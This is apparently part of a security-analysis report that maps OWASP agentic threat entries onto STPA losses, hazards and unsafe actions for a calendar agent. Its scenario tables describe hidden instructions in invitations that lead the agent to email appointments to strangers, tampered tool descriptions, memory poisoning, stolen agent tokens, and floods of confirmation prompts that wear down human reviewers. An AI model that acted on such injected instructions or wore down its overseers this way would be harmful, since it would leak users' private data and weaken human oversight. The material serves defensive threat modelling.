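"Data exfiltration", the unauthorised removal of data from a system, is harder to place because the term can cover everything from the attacker's instruction to the attacker reading the result. For the calendar agent, the instruction is a cause, sending the data by email is U1, its arrival in the attacker's inbox is H1, and the attacker reading it is L1. The agent could also write private details into an event that the attacker attends, which is U2. The simplest solution is to link exfiltration to the unsafe action that moves the data, since the table already connects that action to H1 and L1.

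There is a similar disagreement about loss of control over AI systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that it can be treated as a harm in itself, although it is more commonly seen as leading to a hazardous state from which harm may follow.

### A different meaning of "hazard"

Some frameworks for agents use "hazard" differently from STPA. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which helps organisations identify and control the risks of agents. Each ARC risk has a failure mode, which is how the system fails, and at least one hazard, defined as "the resulting impact". In STPA a hazard comes before the harm, so ARC's definition is closer to what STPA calls a loss.

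ARC's list of hazards doesn't consist only of losses, however. The table places four of its items in the calendar agent's analysis.

| Hazard in ARC | Closest item for the calendar agent | Kind of item in STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | L1, or H1 until someone reads the data | Loss or hazard |
| Corrupted data | H2 | Hazard |
| Unintended use of an application | U1 or U2 | Unsafe control action |
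| Privilege escalation | No code; could help cause H1 or H2 | Cause |

Privilege escalation is the clearest mismatch. *Risks of agentic systems*, the Singapore government technology agency GovTech's own guide to ARC, describes an agent that exploits badly configured authentication to go from read-only permissions to administrator privileges, then creates unauthorised user accounts. Gaining the privileges is an early stage of this incident, and whatever the new accounts make possible comes later. Khoo and colleagues also list unauthorised privilege escalation in their risk register, where it leads to a hazard. The same item is therefore both a source of harm and a resulting impact. Khoo and colleagues describe their categories as a heuristic, not a strict taxonomy, and the overlap causes few problems when a team is brainstorming.

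A crosswalk that puts everything either analysis calls a hazard into one column will contain errors. "Data breach" would sit beside H1 with a link to L1, so the table would record private information reaching the wrong person as a cause of itself. "Privilege escalation" would look like a fourth outcome to prevent, although it is only one way of reaching H1 or H2. If a threat could lead to H1 through privilege escalation, the team might mark it against both and count one outcome twice. To avoid these errors, the team has to place each ARC item by its description rather than its column heading. Privilege escalation would then move from the hazard column into a loss scenario.

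## Where a threat joins the path to a loss

Like privilege escalation, most of OWASP's threat entries are causes, but a team could still link them to some other part of the analysis. Suppose it links T6 (Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation) in its table to L1, the loss in which private information reaches someone not entitled to it. The link presumably means that an attacker who redirects the agent's goals can cause a leak. It doesn't show how the leak would happen, whether the attack is enough on its own, or what would prevent it. Links to more detailed parts of the analysis show more of this but take longer to justify.

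### Four places to attach a threat

Linking each threat directly to a loss is quickest. The calendar agent has two losses, so 17 threat entries need only 34 yes-or-no judgements, and the team can make them before it has modelled how the agent works. The links should also last, because what stakeholders value changes less often than an agent's tools. The resulting table is good enough for a first meeting about which threats matter, but it doesn't help anyone choose a fix, because so many of the answers are yes. For example, an attacker who can redirect the agent can make it leak an appointment (L1) or move one (L2), and much the same is true of T1, T2 and T3.

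If the team maps threats to the three hazards instead of the two losses, it makes 51 judgements and learns a little more. A mark between T6 and H1 means the attack makes private details available to the wrong person. But the agent can do this by sending an email (U1) or by writing private text into a shared event (U2), and a check on outgoing email stops only U1.

Linking a threat to an unsafe action identifies the tool call involved. For example, a mark between T6 and U1 shows that the tool call is `send_email`. With four unsafe actions, the table requires 68 judgements. Many teams could reasonably stop here, but the table has two limitations. T10 (Overwhelming Human in the Loop) would get the same mark as T6, although T10 only leads the user to approve an email that the agent wrote for some other reason. The table would also have no cell for some attacks, because they produce a hazard without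 any unsafe action by the agent.

Attaching threats to loss scenarios solves both problems, and STPA already places causes there. To include security, Leveson and Thomas add only one question at each point: whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the controller's decisions, or could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or learn its feedback and commands. The entries in a threat catalogue are possible answers to that question.

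Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft braking computer that fails to brake after landing because it has received no sign of touchdown and so treats the aircraft as still in the air. The wheels may be hydroplaning on a wet runway, a filter may be delaying the speed signal, or an adversary may be spoofing it. They put all three causes under one scenario, so an engineer choosing a fix sees the accidental causes and the attack together.

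In one possible loss scenario for the calendar agent, a stranger's invitation contains an instruction to email the week's appointments to an outside address, and the model follows it. The user, tired after a long run of confirmation prompts, approves the email without reading it. The agent calls `send_email` (U1), and the stranger can now read the appointments (H1). T6 explains why the agent wrote the email, and T10 why the user approved it. Since STPA traces each scenario to a hazard and a loss, the team can produce any of the simpler tables from a table of these scenarios by leaving out detail, but it can't recover that detail from a simpler table.

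The drawback is the work of writing scenarios, because their number has no fixed limit, as Carlucci and colleagues found with their coding agent. A team with little time could use the table of losses to discard irrelevant catalogue entries and write scenarios only for the rest.

### Link types

A threat can contribute to a loss scenario in several ways, and the link should record which one applies. The six types below differ by where the threat acts, which can be on the agent's decisions, its information, its commands, or the people and records around it. These types come from neither OWASP nor STPA.

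| Link type | Entry | Example for the calendar agent | What a fix must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes an unsafe action | T6 | An instruction in an invitation makes the agent email appointments to a stranger (U1) | Limit or check the tool call |
| Stops a correct command from being carried out | T4 | A flood of invitations uses up the email quota, so the mail service rejects a correct notification (H3) | Protect the service and detect failed delivery |
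| Falsifies what the agent believes | T5 | The agent wrongly concludes that it has already told the attendees, so it sends nothing (U3) | Check the belief against an independent record |
| Removes a safeguard | T10 | Dozens of prompts wear the user down, and the user approves a leaking email unread | Strengthen or replace the safeguard |
| Hides what happened | T8 | Nobody logged the email's recipient, so the user can't find out who has the details | Keep better records |
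| Restates the unsafe action | T7 | The agent shares private details because that settles a conflict faster (U1) | Find the cause first |

T5 and T6 both end in an unsafe action, but under T6 the agent pursues the wrong goal, though it may have every fact right, while under T5 it pursues the right goal with a false belief. T5 therefore corrupts what STPA calls the process model. Leveson and Thomas describe a braking computer with a flaw close to the one in the T5 example. It doesn't brake because it assumes that an earlier brake command worked. The agent's false belief in the T5 example could come from a line that an attacker planted in an invitation or from the model's own error. Checking the belief against a record of sent mail would catch it in either case.

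Each link has its own type, because a single type for the whole threat entry would misdescribe some scenarios. In the T4 example, the agent acts correctly but the mail service rejects the message, so the scenario leads to H3 without an unsafe action. If the same flood instead exhausted the computing budget before the model could produce the call, the agent would fail to send a needed email. That is unsafe action U3, so the link's type would be "causes an unsafe action".

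T10 and T8 can't cause a leak alone. A worn-down user does no harm until the agent proposes a harmful email, so a scenario with a "removes a safeguard" link is unfinished until it includes another cause. T8 matters mainly after a leak because, without records, the people who oversee the agent get no feedback about it, so it may continue or happen again. Whether being unable to trace an action is also a loss in itself depends on the stakeholders.

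T7 needs the most care because OWASP's summary definition is close to a general description of U1 and U2, so calling T7 their cause explains little. Leveson and Thomas include a half-written scenario in their instructions with the note "Why? This scenario needs to be finished", and a T7 link is likewise a reminder to finish the scenario. If the team uses the longer description of T7, which begins with attackers, the link type is the same as for T6.

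### A stolen agent identity

One scenario for T9 (Identity Spoofing & Impersonation) fits none of the six types. An attacker finds a long-lived API token, a credential that lets software use a service, in badly configured cloud storage. The token belongs to a company's agent, which has a formal identity such as a Microsoft Entra Agent ID. The attacker uses the token to act as the agent across several services until somebody revokes or replaces the token. OWASP notes that the attacker bypasses the agent's conversational interface and the guardrails that go with it.

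Suppose an attacker obtains the token that the calendar agent uses to reach its MCP servers. The attacker calls `list_events` and reads the user's appointments. H1 and L1 have now occurred, although the model has not run and the agent has made no calls. U1 to U4 don't apply because they each describe something the agent does or fails to do, and `list_events` is not a control action in the analysis. A table that links threats to unsafe actions therefore cannot include this attack.

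Rewording U1 to cover any email sent under the agent's identity would let the team map T9 to it, since the attacker could send such emails. But it would also make the fixes listed against U1, such as training the model to resist injections or showing the user a confirmation prompt, seem to protect against the stolen token, even though the attacker never encounters them.

STPA handles the case better without rewording. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to look for scenarios in which the controller sends no command but the equipment responds as if it had. In their example, a hydraulic valve fails and applies an aircraft's brakes during takeoff. An attacker who calls `update_event` or `send_email` with a stolen token likewise causes an action that the agent never commanded. For `list_events`, the question is whether an adversary could learn the feedback. Both scenarios lead directly to a hazard.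 The crosswalk needs a seventh link type for them, which could be called "bypasses the agent".

This link type also shows where a fix could work. The independent check on tool calls that Doshi and colleagues propose will help here only if the attacker's calls also have to pass through it, for example because it sits in front of the MCP servers. Even then, their privacy rule would stop the attacker from emailing the appointments but not from reading them. Tokens that expire quickly would limit how long the attacker could do either.

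In another T9 scenario, an injected prompt makes an agent send malicious emails. This is a plain case of "causes an unsafe action", so T9 needs at least two links of different types.

### Starting from losses or from known attacks

A team can reach the same loss scenario by starting from the threat or from the loss, and security specialists disagree about which to start from. Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security that starts with losses, in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013). They want analysts to focus less on threats as the immediate causes of losses and more on the system structure that lets a threat do damage.

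The case for this order depends on three premises. Designers control their system but not the people who attack it. Many attacks exploit the same weakness, so correcting it also protects against attacks nobody has thought of. And analysts can find the weaknesses without first knowing the attacks.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Leveson and Thomas prompt analysts to ask whether an adversary could spoof a signal, but the prompts don't help them judge who might try or what skill and access they would need. An analyst who had never heard of instructions hidden in invitations might treat `list_events` as ordinary feedback and not examine it further.

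People who have applied or adapted STPA-Sec have also found gaps. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) describes several limitations that appeared when engineers used it on the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, the method pays too little attention to information security problems that are not safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality. The stolen token supports this objection, because the data leaks without any command from the agent. Although L1 is on the list of losses and the prompts mention disclosure, an analyst who concentrated on unsafe commands could easily miss the leak.

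There is little experimental evidence on whether a security team does better to begin with losses or with a list of attacks. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) continues to argue that preventing losses is a problem of control and not just of component failure, and writes that scientific comparisons between the new tools and traditional ones are only beginning. The comparison discussed there is with HAZOP, an older safety technique used in the process industries, so it would not show which starting point is better for a security team.

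Catalogue-led modelling starts from known attacks. Its supporters assume that attackers reuse techniques, so past attacks are a good guide to future ones, and that most teams lack the time or training for a full hazard analysis. Similarly, OWASP says its guide follows no formal methodology because methodologies can put up "cognitive barriers" that deter newcomers. This is a fair point, since a developer can read 17 entries in an afternoon and learn about attacks that a careful analysis from first principles might miss.

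The main objection is that a list of known attacks leaves out accidents and new attacks. The list also gives the team no good way to tell when its work is finished, because the team could work through all 17 entries and still not prevent the leak that the user cares about.

For the calendar agent, starting with losses seems better. The team can't tell a harmful email from a harmless one using the catalogue entries alone, so it needs the losses and unsafe actions before it can say what an attack would achieve. It should then go through the catalogue while writing loss scenarios, because STPA's prompts about adversaries are too general to be enough for that step.

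### Damage scenarios and threat scenarios in road vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, defines harms and attacks separately. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) summarise its terms in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*. A damage scenario is an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or its function and affects a road user. A threat scenario is a potential cause of that damage, in which somebody compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of part of the vehicle. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that makes the threat scenario happen.

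Their example, adapted from the standard, is a headlamp system. In the damage scenario, the headlamps go off unexpectedly while someone is driving at night at medium speed, and the car hits a tree. In the threat scenario, an attacker spoofs the signal that turns the lamps' power switch on or off. The attack path starts at the car's Bluetooth connection and passes through a chain of its control units. STPA would split the damage scenario into a hazard (the dark headlamps) and a loss (the collision).

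The separation matters most for ratings. Analysts rate the impact of the damage scenario and the feasibility of each attack path, and combine the two into a risk value. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) notes that one threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios and that one damage scenario can result from several threat scenarios. When a threat has several damage scenarios, analysts give each its own risk value, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). An attack that could cause either a collision or a minor fault therefore gets a separate risk value for each outcome.

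Marques and colleagues weaken this separation in their own method. They take attack patterns from CAPEC, a public catalogue with more than 500 entries, and base the impact rating on the severity CAPEC assigns to each pattern. But CAPEC's contributors can't know whether a spoofed message will switch off a headlamp or a radio, so only someone who has studied the vehicle can rate its impact.

The standard is compatible with both sides of the dispute about direction. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) says that analysts work loss-first when they identify threat scenarios for each damage scenario, but that they also use threat scenarios to find which parts of the vehicle need protection. They can also trace attack paths down from a threat scenario or up from known vulnerabilities.

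In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology*, Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022) connect the standard to STPA at the loss scenario. They studied Apollo, an open-source system for self-driving cars, and found 4 hazards and 21 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the planning software sends an erroneous trajectory to the control software, and the car gets too close to an obstacle. The analysts conclude from the word "erroneous" that they must protect the integrity of that message, and then ask how an attacker could violate it, for example by spoofing. Their software used such results to list 246 attack paths.

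This order lets Dantas and colleagues argue that their security analysis considers every cause of a hazard that the safety analysis found. The argument doesn't cover causes that the safety analysis missed. They also point out that a safety analysis gives no reason to protect confidentiality, because a leak doesn't cause a crash. That limit comes from considering only safety losses. The calendar agent's L1 is itself a leak, so an analysis that starts from L1 gives a reason to protect confidentiality.

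### A survey that links threats without causal order

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and sorts the threats into 32 families. Its table describes each family by four attributes: the part of the system it affects, the boundary through which it enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it. A family can have several labels under each attribute. The table is useful, but it isn't about causes. Baek and colleagues state that the labels don't represent an order of events and that those in one row need not occur together in any one attack.

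The row for contextual data leakage lists memory and knowledge as the affected part and confidentiality as the violated property. It also lists the boundaries between the agent and its tools, other agents and humans. The calendar agent's team could conclude from this that it should look at the boundary with the tools, but not that the agent sends private data out through a tool, since the row doesn't specify which way anything moves. The row also doesn't describe what a user would lose.

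The attributes are instead used to compare what researchers have tested. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that ran attacks and released materials such as code or prompts. Sixteen used single agents. Most of the evidence concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safety restrictions), memory poisoning and attacks through tools, with less on human oversight. A team may therefore find more published tests to support a T6 link than a T10 link, although Baek and colleagues caution that their selection doesn't represent all the research.

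### MATRA and the OpenClaw case study

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with harms and brings in the catalogues later. Analysts first map the system's data flows and ask stakeholders how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. They use the answers to list impact scenarios, then build an attack tree for each one. The scenario is at the top of the tree, and below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve. Under each objective are techniques for achieving it, and under each technique are the specific routes available in the system. Analysts consult OWASP's lists and other catalogues when they choose the techniques.

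The case study is about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Van hamme and colleagues imagine a developer who runs an online booking business and lets the agent read customers' emails, send messages, run commands and use the live database. They identify nine impact scenarios and rate eight of them as high impact.

In one attack scenario, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions, and the agent retrieves other customers' records and sends them out. The attacker has two objectives, to manipulate the model and to get the data out, and must achieve both. Analysts rate the likelihood of each route to an objective as low, moderate or high, and keep the highest rating because they assume an attacker will take the easiest route. They then take the lowest rating among the objectives, because the attack fails if any objective fails. Here both objectives are rated high,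 which combined with a high impact gives the maximum risk score of 9.

If the developer runs the agent's commands in a container without network access, the attacker can no longer use a command to upload the records. The risk score stays at 9 because the agent can still email the records or put them in the address of an image that the developer's chat app loads automatically. Also restricting who the agent can email and removing such addresses from its messages lowers the score to 3, even though the model is still just as easy to manipulate. A single mark linking prompt injection to stolen records would not show that blocking one route leaves the others open.

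Van hamme and colleagues use the same kind of tree for a case with no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of its database command and cancels the paid bookings too. In this tree, "unexpected LLM behaviour" replaces manipulation, and the risk is 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the risk to 3, but the agent could then no longer carry out the developer's request. They also suggest having a person confirm each change, which would let the agent carry out the request but depends on the kind of safeguard that T10 attacks.

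The scores rest on expert judgement rather than measured attacks. Van hamme and colleagues accept that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. The trees represent safeguards by lowering the likelihoods of the routes they protect. An attack that only removes a safeguard, such as T10, therefore has no obvious place of its own in the trees, and an analyst would have to raise the likelihood of every route the safeguard protected.

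## One threat, several hazards: building the many-to-many table

An attack tree has no obvious place for T10 (Overwhelming Human in the Loop), but in a table it gets a row like any other threat. The calendar agent's table has rows for six of OWASP's threat entries and columns for the four unsafe actions, U1 to U4. The team marks a cell only if it can write a loss scenario in which the threat contributes to the action. The other eleven entries have no row because each has nothing to act on in this agent, would repeat an existing scenario, or doesn't fit this kind of cell.

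### The twelve links

| Threat | Action | Scenario | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 Tool Misuse | U1 | An invitation gives a stranger's address as that of the user's assistant, so the agent copies the stranger in when it emails attendees about a private meeting | H1 |
| T2 | U2 | An invitation asks for a note of anything it clashes with, so the agent writes "dentist's appointment" into the event, where the stranger can read it | H1, H2 |
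| T4 Resource Overload | U3 | A flood of invitations uses up the computing budget, and the run ends after the agent has moved a meeting but before it has emailed anyone | H3 |
| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | U2 | An invitation mentions a rule against meetings before ten, and the agent restates the rule in its plan until it treats it as the user's own and moves a nine o'clock meeting | H2 |
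| T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | U1 | A hidden instruction in an invitation makes the agent email the week's appointments to a stranger | H1 |
| T6 | U2 | A hidden instruction makes the agent paste the week's appointments into an event that the stranger attends | H1, H2 |
| T6 | U3 | A hidden instruction tells the agent to stop sending notifications, so it moves the next meeting and tells nobody | H3 |
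| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | U1 | Dozens of invitations produce dozens of confirmation prompts, and the user approves, unread, an email to colleagues that mentions the dentist | H1 |
| T10 | U2 | After the same run of prompts, the user approves a new description for a work meeting that mentions the dentist | H1, H2 |
| T17 Supply Chain Compromise | U1 | Someone tampers with the description of `send_email`, which now tells the agent to copy every message to an outside "archive" | H1 |
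| T17 | U2 | A tampered description of `update_event` tells the agent to list the user's other appointments in every event it changes | H1, H2 |
| T17 | U3 | A tampered calendar server replies to each update that it has already told the attendees, so the agent sends no email | H3 |

Some of these links depend on choices that another team might make differently. OWASP puts agent hijacking under both T2 and T6, so this table uses T6 when the agent has taken on the attacker's goal. It uses T2 when the agent is still trying to resolve a conflict and inform the attendees, and the attacker has only influenced what it puts into a call. Leaving out a call is not tool misuse, so T2 has no link to U3.

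T4 has only one link because its effect depends on when the budget runs out. If it runs out before the update, the agent changes nothing and the attendees' details stay correct. If the mail service rejects the email, H3 follows without an unsafe action, so the table has no cell for that scenario.

The row for T5 depends on how strictly the team reads the definition. An agent that wrongly believes it has already told the attendees also sends no email, and a team could reasonably count that as T5 leading to U3, which would bring the total to 13 links. The table uses a narrower reading, in which the hallucination has to compound. According to OWASP, this can happen in a single agent through reflection, self-critique or memory. The belief about the email is one mistake that the agent acts on at once, whereas the agent gives the rule about early meetings more authority each time it restates it.

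In both T10 scenarios, the other cause is that the model fails to recognise the dentist's appointment as private.

A real attack resembles the link between T17 and U1. Postmark, which sends email for other software, warned of a fake package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The attacker published it under Postmark's name, built trust over 15 versions, and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that sent blind copies of emails to an outside server. If the calendar agent used this package, its call to `send_email` could be faultless, because the leak would happen after the call. H1 would then occur without U1, and a check on the agent's calls would not detect it. In the table's scenario, the tampered description instead gets the agent itself to add the address.

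Without the scenarios, the table is just a grid. C marks a link that helps explain why the agent acts unsafely, whether the threat changes its goals, beliefs or ability to finish a task. R marks a link that removes a safeguard.

| | U1: email discloses private detail | U2: unauthorised update | U3: no email after update | U4: email before update is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | C | C | | |
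| T4 | | | C | |
| T5 | | C | | |
| T6 | C | C | C | |
| T10 | R | R | | |
| T17 | C | C | C | |

Half of the 24 cells are empty, including all of U4's column.

### Reading by row and by column

Each row shows which unsafe actions and hazards one threat can lead to. T6 and T17 can each lead to three unsafe actions and, through them, all three hazards. Rows are most useful when the team learns of an attack. If a supplier announces that someone has tampered with its MCP server, the team can read the T17 row and check recent emails for extra recipients, recent events for unexpected text, and recent updates for missing notifications.

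A column shows which threats a constraint on one action would address. Leveson and Thomas note that constraints and hazards need not match one-to-one, since a single constraint might prevent several hazards. A single constraint might also address several threats. The privacy rule that Doshi and colleagues propose for `send_email` applies regardless of what led to the call, so it is relevant to all four threats in U1's column.

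Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model defines a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool, whatever the cause. An analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found leaks, such as private data in an external email, but it found none once the rules were added. The rules still allowed the agent to reschedule an event and email the participants.

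The rule could address at most four threats, and in practice it may stop fewer. It relies on confidentiality labels from the MCP servers, so somebody who has tampered with the calendar server (T17) could label everything public. Doshi and colleagues think that a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but that an open market of tools would need something more, such as certification. The rule could also fail to stop T10, because it lets the user confirm that private information may go into an email, and a worn-down user might confirm without reading.

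Doshi and colleagues mention a cruder, conservative policy that would need no labels. It blocks `send_email` after any call to `list_events`, so that no private event details can get into an email. But the calendar agent has to look at the calendar to find a conflict, so this policy would also block the notification that should follow, and every update would end in U3. A team should check how a fix for one column affects the others before adopting it.

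U3 is harder to constrain because the notification rule requires an action instead of forbidding one. A component that inspects calls can refuse a bad one, but it can't make an interrupted run continue. To deal with T4, it would have to send the notifications itself or reverse the update.

### Why the number of links is a poor measure of risk

A mark means only that somebody could write a plausible scenario, so the number of marks in each row is a poor basis for ranking the threats. Such a ranking would put T6 and T17 at the top and T4 and T5 at the bottom. T17 has three marks because a person who controls a server can do many things with it, but those marks don't indicate how often anyone gains control of one. T4 has one mark, although using up the agent's computing budget with a flood of invitations takes much less skill.

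The marks don't measure severity either. T5's only mark could represent a missed hospital appointment, while T6's mark under U3 could represent a colleague arriving half an hour early. A team that wants a ranking has to rate the likelihood of each scenario and the severity of each loss separately.

The count also depends on how the catalogue divides up the threats. T2's marks are in the same columns as two of T6's, so merging the two entries would reduce the number of links from twelve to ten without changing how safe the agent is. Merging is reasonable. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model of robots that use language models, draws on several sources because no single catalogue covers all of the robot's ordinary computing, perception and language-model planner, and it combines entries that overlap.

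The number of links can even fall when the agent becomes more dangerous. If the developer removed the confirmation prompts, the user would lose a safeguard, but T10 would no longer apply, so its row and its two links would disappear from the table.

### Multiplying the tables

The grid connects threats to unsafe actions, and the hazard analysis already connects unsafe actions to hazards. A team might hope to combine the two and find out which hazards each threat can cause. If it writes 1 for a link of either type and 0 for an empty cell, each table becomes a matrix, and it can multiply them:

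```
      U1 U2 U3 U4          H1 H2 H3            H1 H2 H3
T2     1  1  0  0     U1    1  0  0      T2     2  1  0
T4     0  0  1  0     U2    1  1  0      T4     0  0  1
T5     0  1  0  0  x  U3    0  0  1   =  T5     1  1  0
T6     1  1  1  0     U4    0  0  1      T6     2  1  1
T10    1  1  0  0                        T10    2  1  0
T17    1  1  1  0                        T17    2  1  1
```

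For each threat and hazard, the team multiplies the threat's row in the first matrix by the hazard's column in the second, action by action, and adds up the products. The sum is the number of actions through which the threat seems to lead to the hazard. For example, T2 has a 2 under H1 because it can expose private details by email (U1) or in the text of an event (U2), and the scenarios support both.

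In the only T5 scenario, the agent moves a meeting to the wrong time, and nobody learns anything private. Yet the sum for T5 and H1 is (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 0) = 1, which seems to mean that T5 can expose private details. The sum is 1 because T5 leads to U2, and U2 exposes private details in other scenarios, where the agent changes an event's text.

The multiplication gives 17 paths from a threat through an action to a hazard, and the scenarios support 16 of them. The false path, from T5 to H1, could still waste effort. A team that trusted it might add privacy labels as a defence against T5, although labels would not stop the agent from moving a meeting. If someone later writes a scenario in which the agent discloses something because of a falsehood it keeps repeating, that scenario would justify linking T5 to H1, which the multiplication alone does not.

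### The connection trap

*A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970), a founding paper on databases built from tables, calls this error the connection trap. In Codd's example, one set of links connects each supplier to the parts it supplies, and another connects each part to the projects that use it. A designer who follows the links from a supplier, through its parts, to the projects might conclude that the supplier supplies all of those projects, but a project may get the part from another supplier.

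An example from the same paper shows how this happens. Supplier 1 supplies part 1, and supplier 2 supplies parts 1 and 2. Project 1 uses both parts, and project 2 uses only part 1. Joining the two tables on part gives five combinations of supplier, part and project. But only three of these might be true: supplier 1 provides part 1 to project 2, and supplier 2 provides both parts to project 1. In that case supplier 1 has no dealings with project 1, even though the tables connect them through part 1. Both sets of combinations produce the same two tables, so nobody can tell from them which set is true.

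Codd calls part 1 a point of ambiguity because it has more than one supplier and more than one project. In the calendar agent's tables, U2 is a point of ambiguity because it is linked to five threats and two hazards. U1 and U3 each have several threats but only one hazard, so they can't produce a false link. The step from hazards to losses can't produce one either, since each hazard in the example leads to one loss.

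Codd associated the trap with older databases in which records pointed to one another. In *Codd's First Relational Papers*, Date objects that tables are just as prone to it, and that the mistake is misinterpreting the derived table, not deriving it. On this view, the 1 for T5 and H1 correctly records that T5 leads to a kind of action that can expose private details, and the team goes wrong only if it concludes that T5 exposes them.

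Security teams already combine crosswalks in this way. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) describes an online catalogue of mappings with a tool that compares two documents through a third that both link to. In one example, a configuration management requirement in the first document and four items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework all link to a control called CM-8 in the shared document, so an analyst can start by comparing the requirement with those four items. NIST calls such pairs only potentially related, even when the listed relationship is "equal", and doesn't consider the inferences verified or authoritative. It also warns that the paired items may differ greatly in level of detail. The calendar agent's team could use its multiplied matrix with the same caution, as a list of combinations to investigate.

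### Storing whole scenarios

The team could remove the false path by splitting U2 in two. U2a would be a call to `update_event` with a time or text that the user did not authorise, and U2b would be a call that makes private text visible to attendees who are not entitled to see it. A call that writes "dentist's appointment" into a work meeting would count as both. U2a would lead only to H2 and U2b only to H1, so every action would lead to exactly one hazard, and Codd shows that no ambiguity can arise in that case. T5 would link to U2a but not to U2b. The grid would then have 16 links, one for each path that the scenarios support.

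This works until the team connects the actions to something else, such as safeguards. For example, a confirmation prompt is a safeguard against U1, and T10 is linked to U1. If the team multiplied those two tables, the result would list confirmation prompts as a defence against T10, even though T10 works by sending people too many of them.

Storing each scenario whole is safer. Each record would hold the threats involved and the link type of each, any unsafe action, the hazard, any safeguards that would interrupt the scenario, and a sentence connecting them. The team can then produce a smaller table by dropping columns and deleting duplicate rows, which Codd calls projection. If the records are right, every remaining pair is right. For the calendar agent, projection gives 12 links between threats and hazards, whereas multiplication gave 13.

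Whole records also show which threats act together. The grid marks both T6 and T10 under U1, but a reader can't tell whether either is enough for a leak or whether the leak needs both. If the agent must ask before it emails an outsider, the T6 scenario also needs the user's approval, so its record could name T10 as well. In the T10 scenario about the dentist, the other cause is the model's own mistake, and T6 isn't involved. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* lists threats for each interaction between parts of the robot, but it also records combinations by tracing attack chains that cross two or more trust boundaries, the points where data passes between more and less trusted parts of the system.

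Storing scenarios takes more work than ticking cells, and the records have to be kept up to date. That is easy with twelve scenarios, but a team with hundreds, like Carlucci and colleagues, would probably have to group them first.

### When the agent changes

The marks hold only for an agent with these three tools and no memory between sessions. If the developer adds long-term memory, T1 (Memory Poisoning) needs its own row, because false data can remain after the session in which it arrived. One invitation could add a false note to memory that a stranger is the user's assistant (U1), that the user never meets before ten (U2), or that attendees receive notifications automatically (U3).

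T5 would also gain a link to U3, even on the narrow reading. The agent might wrongly conclude that attendees receive notifications automatically, store this conclusion, and rely on it in every later run.

The other rows keep the same marks, although some of the scenarios behind them become worse. In OWASP's threat model of an office copilot, an attacker who poisons the copilot's memory can extract data every time the user interacts with it. This recurring leak would have the same mark in the grid as a leak that happens once.

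Removing `send_email` changes more of the table, because U1, U3 and U4 all describe a call, or a missing call, to that tool, and their columns disappear. Five of the twelve links remain, all under U2, and T4's row is empty. T2, T6, T10 and T17 can still lead to H1 through the text of events, much as OWASP's copilot leaks data through a calendar invitation, so removing email would not prevent every leak. H3 also remains. Unless the calendar service notifies attendees itself, every update leaves them with outdated details, and the cause is now the system's design instead of an error in a particular run.

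### What another team can reuse

The relevant entries vary across OWASP's three example threat models. The office copilot has 11 entries, the smart-home camera system has 10 and the expense claims agent has 9. Only six entries appear in all three: T1, T2, T3, T6, T7 and T8. Even a shared entry covers different actions in each system. Under T2, the copilot leaks data in a calendar invitation, the camera agent clears its intrusion logs, and the expense agent emails customer records to an attacker. The camera team could therefore reuse the definition of T2 from the calendar agent's table, but not any of the marks in that row.

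Another team could reuse the list of threat entries, as long as it notes their catalogue version. It could also reuse the link types, the format of the scenario records, and the rules for separating T2 from T6 and for reading T5.

The losses and hazards can serve as a first draft for the new team's stakeholders to correct. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a short, abstract list of hazards and refining it into sub-hazards later if necessary. Abstract hazards are also easier to reuse, since H1 would suit almost any assistant that handles private information, whereas a sub-hazard about text in calendar events would not. Leveson and Thomas also note that analysts can often reuse control structures from earlier applications, so two agents with the same email tool could share U1 and start from the same constraint.

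Labels could make some columns reusable even when the tools differ. Doshi and colleagues want every MCP server to label what its tools can do, so that a developer could block private data from any tool that writes to the outside world. A single column for writing to the outside world would cover emails, chat messages and public code contributions. Each team would still have to write its own scenarios before marking the cells, since the mark for T10, for example, depends on whether anyone reviews the tool calls.

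## Threat entries that match no loss

Eleven of OWASP's 17 entries have no row in the calendar agent's grid, but four of them still lead to a loss on the list. Rows for T1 (Memory Poisoning), T3 (Privilege Compromise) and T16 (Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse) would only repeat leaks and unwanted changes that other rows describe. T9 (Identity Spoofing & Impersonation) leads to a leak through a stolen token, without any unsafe action by the agent. The other seven (T7, T8 and T11 to T15) are each at least partly an unmapped entry, which is a threat entry for which the analysis contains no loss.

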